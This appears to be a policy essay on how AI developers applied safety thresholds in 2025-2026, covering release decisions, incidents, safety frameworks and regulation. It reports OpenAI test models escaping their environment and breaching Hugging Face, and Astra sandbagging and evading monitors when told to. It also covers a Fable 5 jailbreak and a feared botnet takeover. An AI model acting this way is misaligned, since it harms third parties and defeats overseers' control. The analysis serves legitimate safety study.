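Because the protections were ready, Anthropic could switch them on when it launched Opus 4 in May 2025 instead of delaying the launch to build them. This is the clearest case of a safety buffer working as intended, since Anthropic saw one model in advance that the threshold was near and used the time to prepare. Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

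### Claude Mythos Preview and a restriction no threshold required

Anthropic voluntarily restricted its next especially worrying model, Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, it had dropped cyberattacks from its policy's thresholds and finished an early version of the model. Signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behavior for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. The company had never held such a review before, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its own systems.

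Internal use began on February 24. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, without human help. In April, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners to use in defending important software. Anthropic stated in the system card, a report published with the model, that its decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

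Holding the model back showed serious restraint and probably gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use a similar model. It also exposed a gap in the policy. The written thresholds would have allowed Anthropic to release one of the most capable hacking tools ever built to everyone, so the public was relying on the company's executives to decide against it.

The 24-hour review also offered limited protection because it covered an early version of the model. Epoch AI found that an early version was much weaker at cyberattacks than the one partners received in April, so staff were using a model whose abilities kept growing after its first check. Anthropic also admitted that, late in its evaluation, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It still judged catastrophic risk to be low, but called it alarming that the world was heading toward superhuman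 systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

### Claude Fable 5 and the government's order

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on June 9, 2026, about two months after the restricted release. It offered the model as Claude Fable 5 for general use, with new safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners, with some of those safeguards removed.

When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The classifiers passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, but more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. Anthropic also began keeping records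 of all use of such models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

In a bug bounty program, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the UK's AISI made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that staff would notice before anyone used one widely. This approach is realistic for misuse that takes weeks, but it offers less protection if one successful session is enough to do great harm.

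Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to DW, Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

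In its reply to the order, Anthropic (2026) disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous, writing that it had unlocked only routine defensive work that the company's safeguards blocked out of caution. The reported demonstration exploited a single flaw, and every other model the company tested could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were fair, the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have. This argument relies on the moving baseline. It answers the specific complaint well, but it doesn't rule out a jailbreak that unlocks Fable 5's stronger abilities.

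Anthropic later restored access to both models. The order shows that an outside authority can reverse a company's release decision within days. But the government used export controls to restrict access by nationality, even though an American criminal could do just as much harm with a dangerous jailbreak.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws, before the company had decided whether to release one of them. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that was not yet public. OpenAI said they had become "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to extreme lengths to get its solution. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment,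 Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), they also entered four other platforms, caused disruption and took data.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, Sol was safer when customers used it than in OpenAI's own test, because such tests give a highly capable model weak restrictions and a reason to break in, and only the test environment protects everyone else.

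Developers following a staged plan can't avoid the risk from testing by testing less, because they need the tests to find out which stage a model has reached. They need a check before a dangerous test as well as after it. Before the test, someone should have to show that the environment will contain a model somewhat stronger than the testers expect.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes an earlier incident in which test agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. Under a staged plan, developers are supposed to learn from repeated small failures, but OpenAI learned from these too late to protect Hugging Face.

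Outside testers make a company's claims more credible, but they don't remove the danger, because each one is another place where the developer has to contain its model. OpenAI reported that its testing partner Irregular had meant to keep some evaluations off the internet, but a configuration error gave the models access.

### Danger during training

Some reinforcement learning tasks let a model run code or use tools connected to other systems while its abilities are still growing. The model may therefore be able to do damage during training, before anyone has tested that version of it.

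Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered most dangerous. It did not monitor every training or test run in which models used tools. Immediately after the incident, it paused its top models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

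OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

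This rule rightly lets staff act before they are sure that something is wrong. But the two delays together can last an hour, which is a long time for a program that works much faster than a person. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. A company under pressure to move faster could free up a good deal of computing power by monitoring less.

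### Danger during internal use

Employees give a model far more access than a typical customer would. They may let it edit the company's code, run experiments or help train its successor. A model with bad aims could use that access to weaken safeguards the company relies on at later stages, and a mistake could do similar damage.

In one case, early internal use helped OpenAI find a problem while it was still small. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time. Staff saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

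In this case, all four conditions for learning from failure held. OpenAI published this account on July 20, one day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and presented the experience as support for iterative deployment. It does support it, but it also shows that the company's ordinary tests had not been good enough to protect its own staff.

Both companies have since added some kind of check before internal use. OpenAI required its next major model, Astra, to pass an evaluation of its behavior before staff could use it, which was stricter than the day-long review of Mythos Preview. Documents written for regulators focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

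### Theft of an unreleased model

A company that decides not to release a model still has its parameters, which somebody could steal. LeCun's promise that engineers would not deploy an unsafe system is incomplete because, once they have trained it, they also have to guard it or delete it.

Anthropic says ASL-3 included more than 100 security measures. For example, two people have to authorize access to the parameters, and the company restricts which programs can run on employees' computers. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the parameters, which works because a large model takes up a lot of space. If the parameters fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under half an hour at ten gigabits per second, but would need more than 18 days at ten megabits per second, giving staff much longer to notice.

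Anthropic designed these measures mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. A state intelligence service could have more money and could recruit Anthropic employees, so the protection may be weakest against some of the most capable thieves. The parameters can also be stolen during training, so a security upgrade that came only at release would leave them exposed for months. OpenAI now encrypts the copies it saves during training.

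### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI was already repairing its research systems when it began testing Astra's abilities in August 2026. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

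OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools and let safety research move to the stricter systems first. On August 18, many projects were still waiting.

Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in its training data, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this version too, and it used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new ways into both. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

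OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that it was Critical. The company had been strengthening safeguards since the first warning, 27 days before the release, so acting on "cannot rule out" had the intended effect, and the short gap is less alarming than it looks. Even so, outsiders had only two days' notice, and OpenAI published the detailed safety results at launch, so nobody outside its circle of testers could examine the case for release beforehand. OpenAI had also restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on August 28, before it announced the Critical finding.

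### What OpenAI released

The public version of Astra refused many cyber requests, and OpenAI initially gave the most advanced abilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed. OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring would have to catch the requests that Astra didn't refuse.

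The company also tested whether Astra would repeat what its earlier models had done. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without the safeguards of its public version, tried to attack those systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehavior as Sol.

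These results favor release, but OpenAI reported on the same day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade detection, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside ordinary text.

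At the first Critical level, monitoring, a safeguard OpenAI relied on heavily, had become weaker. OpenAI answered that Astra was less inclined to misbehave and that monitoring was only a second layer of protection. That may be true, but the evidence for good behavior came from tests that Astra could often recognize, and Apollo Research had found its own tests of the model close to useless for that reason. If the model behaved well only when it suspected a test, weaker monitoring would make its misbehavior harder to discover after release.

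OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a favorable answer. Fortune (2026) reports that it was courting customers who would use its models for cyber defense and saw these sales as a critical source of revenue. The abilities that made Astra dangerous also made it valuable. OpenAI admitted that its restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work, so its caution did have a downside for the company, at least at first.

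### Safety documentation for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs could continue. The Hugging Face incident and the pauses after it had shown that such a check was needed during training.

Developers could write this documentation as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a particular setting. For a training run, the developer would instead have to argue that training can safely continue to a stated point. The developer would need evidence that the model cannot reach outside systems, that monitors cover everything it does, that it has behaved well so far, and that thieves cannot easily copy it. OpenAI had already held back its largest run pending smaller experiments on the first three.

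A safety case for release describes a finished model, but a model in training keeps changing, so a safety case for training has to specify when it stops being valid. Suppose engineers have shown that a test environment can contain a model that solves 20% of a set of escape problems. They might approve training until the model solves 30%, then stop and test the environment again. Without such a limit, they could still be relying on evidence from a weaker model when the model had become strong enough to escape.

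Writing the argument down would help even if nobody outside the company read it at the time. Engineers would have to state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague, and after an accident investigators could see which assumption had been wrong. But a company could produce the document as a formality. The requirement becomes a real check only if the reviewer has the authority to delay an expensive run and does not report to the people who want it to continue.

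### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The November 2026 decision concerned the pace of Anthropic's research more than the abilities of any one model. In April, Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview did not meet its threshold, which then meant compressing two years of AI progress into one. The model had improved on its predecessors by more than expected from the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. It was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

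On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Earlier that month, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

Declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast is good practice when the danger is AI speeding up its own development, because waiting for proof uses up the time left to respond. Anthropic also had reasons to keep quiet, since the declaration invites closer scrutiny. But companies can also be candid about risk in a securities filing because investors may sue over dangers they failed to disclose.

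The declaration gives people time only if it leads to action. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing this threshold can lead to an outside review but does not by itself require the company to slow down. Anthropic had found the threshold hard to define, so outsiders would also struggle to say when the condition had ended or how much worse it had become.

### How far the thresholds changed the outcome

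The checks affected what companies did. Without them, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 with weaker protections. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Constantin wrote that OpenAI's August announcement might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

Thresholds were only partly responsible for these precautions. OpenAI's two-week training pause came after a break-in, and the company would probably have tightened security that summer even if Astra had been a weaker model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though no threshold required it. Accidents and the judgment of individual executives prompted many of the precautions that scheduled checks are meant to prompt in a staged plan. Opus 4 is the best example of the planned process leading to precautions on its own, but it was also the easiest case because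 the protections were ready and affected few customers.

All three models reached the public in some form. This could mean that the safeguards were good enough every time, or that the companies judged them leniently. Three approvals are too few to tell which. Even a strict, independent reviewer who rejected one model in four would have a 42% chance of approving three in a row.

Government agencies and outside testers helped the companies, but the companies set the standard, decided what evidence was enough and made the release decisions. When Opus 4 came out, the discussion-forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that such plans were voluntary in the United States. Some states have since made parts of them law, but the companies still decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize"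 severe harm, but no refusal rate or number of jailbreaks would automatically have blocked Astra's release. If a company published such limits before it had test results, outsiders could at least tell whether the model had met them.

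## What would make a developer stop?

LeCun predicts that if engineers can't make a system safe, nobody will build it. A rough test came in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. If LeCun is right, a company whose chief scientist believed this should have stopped scaling up its models until somebody solved the problem. Pachocki said OpenAI was prepared to hold back when necessary, but he announced no slowdown, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November. He was writing about future systems and did not call the existing ones unsafe, so the prediction did not clearly fail, but a developer can evidently carry on despite serious doubts.

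### Why neither company wants to wait alone

In this invented example, two rival companies each have a new model whose safeguards need six more months of work. The scores show how much one company values each outcome, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 0 |
| Company releases | 7 | 4 |

Both companies do best when both wait. But a company that waits alone gets the worst result, because it loses customers and the rival's model may do the same damage anyway. If a company thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* and releasing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Waiting is better only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. So even if LeCun is right that nobody wants a dangerous system on the market, two companies that distrust each other could both release one.

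Extra rivals make this worse. If a single rival's release removes the benefit of waiting, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them wait is 59% with five rivals and 53% with six. The company would wait with five rivals but not with six.

With these scores, trust would solve the problem. It would not if releasing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, because each company would do better by releasing, whatever its rival did, even though both would still prefer waiting together to releasing together. Somebody would then have to change the scores. A penalty of more than 4 points for releasing early would make waiting the better choice in every case.

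### How competition entered the safety frameworks

Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In version 2.2 of the framework, from May 2025, Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

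Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But its former commitment to a security standard meant to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

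Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which now means one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
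- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners. The present situation is close to that. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

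Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are useful, particularly the public announcement. But if every company promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, that company would largely determine how safe they all were.

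### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic gave several reasons besides competition. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available before such studies could finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

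Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought that would defeat the purpose of having them.

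Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a blog post. He stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and thought that sufficient regulation did not look likely. GovAI also reports the argument that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument, since a company that judges its own models will be tempted to judge them leniently when the consequences are severe. But it is at least as good a reason to let somebody else judge the models as it is to remove the consequences.

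GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly, and they preferred dropping it openly. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they valued its new risk reports, which cover some internal models as well as public ones.

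GovAI's analysis also contains much of the critics' case. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway, the reaction will be much weaker than if it had broken the promise. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them think the promise was binding. Other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

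The critics are right that the rewrite made it harder to rely on the staged plan's fifth premise, that a developer without adequate safeguards stops. The company that introduced these promises concluded within three years that it could not keep the most important one on its own. Its honesty about this is useful because it shows regulators where a voluntary system fails.

GovAI added that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei did so in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

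### Developers who follow

A pause by the leading companies also does not stop the developers trailing them. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

If that gap holds, a company that keeps a finished model from the public for five months protects people from its abilities for about three of them. After that, criminals can download something comparable, and nobody can recall it. The estimate is rough, because open-weight models may be further behind on a particular dangerous ability than on benchmarks in general. Withholding a model may also slow down some followers, who train their models on the answers of closed ones.

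Even three months has some value if defenders use it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends using the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that criminals could attack. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. But a delay helps more with software flaws, which engineers can patch in weeks, than with biological weapons, which take much longer to defend against.

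### What can the law compel?

A law can apply to every company in its territory at once, so none of them has to wait alone. The laws and bills of 2026 differ greatly in what they could make a developer do.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | None |
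| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Similar to California's | None |
| EU AI Act | Law | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | Yes, within the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators; accept liability for some harms | Yes, and it could limit how fast capability grows |

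*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The evidence can then inform later laws. This approach is a sensible start when regulators know little, and New York and Illinois have followed it.

SB 53 also makes voluntary promises legally binding, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so a $1 million fine would hardly affect a decision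 about a major release. Public embarrassment and lawsuits would probably matter more.

European law is stronger. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or require its developer to withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.2 billion. Developers that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise to go ahead only if they find the severe risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. A company that loses the European market can still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

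Congress has been slow to agree on anything comparable. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with the aim of replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In September, Congress still had no consensus, and President Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

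According to the news site Transformer, all three federal proposals, as of December, would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding safety standards, so its regulator would have little to judge a model against. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. METR has estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.5 months. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold in those 18 months.

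The US government has already restrained companies without such a law. In June, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The same month, it used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Officials can act fast, but companies cannot prepare for an unpublished standard, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted because of danger or for some other reason.

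### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

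In the two-company example, evaluators could make each company more confident that its rival is waiting. That could be enough if distrust is the only obstacle. The evaluators would have to be free to tell outsiders what they found, and METR's critical reviews of Anthropic suggest this is possible. But evaluators who can only watch and report cannot stop a company that openly decides to go ahead. Stopping it would require a regulator to act on their findings.

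### The calls to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing the whole industry. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

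Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. LeCun similarly argued that nobody could make turbojets safe before they were invented. Amodei thought that by 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other laboratories, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. He accepted that this would have drawbacks but thought it worth doing to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)).

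The companies cannot simply agree among themselves, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption, but Constantin points out that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for one. The companies would also have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* says that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and that OpenAI will probably find agreement difficult. Anthropic, for example, disputes Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss.

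On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed a law with five main elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to slow the whole industry. The government could block both releases and internal training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

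Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will try a 14-day waiting period of its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors do not always react badly to a short delay, though one day of trading is weak evidence. OpenAI's pause on Astra work in August also shows that a company will sometimes wait alone when the wait is brief.

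Microsoft joined in December. It wants legally binding government tests of the most advanced models before release, and stricter limits on AI research as that research becomes more autonomous. It also wants legislation letting governments respond to other dangerous abilities in steps, from demanding information to restricting access to computing power. For especially consequential systems, it proposes an emergency brake controlled by someone outside the system. These proposals would give a regulator more options than approving or banning a model, which could make it more willing to act early.

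One objection is that large companies ask for rules to keep out smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. The concern is reasonable, though it is weaker for rules that apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Amodei also says that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that following the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection might want the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points.

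Amodei calls Anthropic's wider strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company can get its rivals to copy its safety practices, partly because skilled people prefer to work where those practices are good. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead also draws rivals into building more powerful systems, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Both admissions weaken safety as a reason for staying ahead.

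### How much time would the proposals buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed Amodei's proposals but estimated that they would delay the most dangerous systems only a little. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared the proposals using a model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
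|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout the takeoff. The estimate for the longer period also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

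Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining did far worse in the same model, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Researchers keep working during the delay, so the later run can use better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic also had other goals for those six weeks, such as better protection against theft, which could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. But pausing one part of a company's work doesn't necessarily give its engineers more time before the next dangerous capability.

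Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research than block models whose safeguards fall short of a threshold. Under a threshold rule, somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and risk assessment is not yet good enough to settle disputes about that. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

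The deepest disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the country resume research as slowly as its lead allowed.

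Amodei's own figures give Lifland some support. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American slowdown could use up that lead before the safety work was finished, unless export controls on chips widened the lead or China slowed down too. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China, but Lifland objects that his November essay hardly mentions it. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two governments respond to an accident but would not limit what either country builds.
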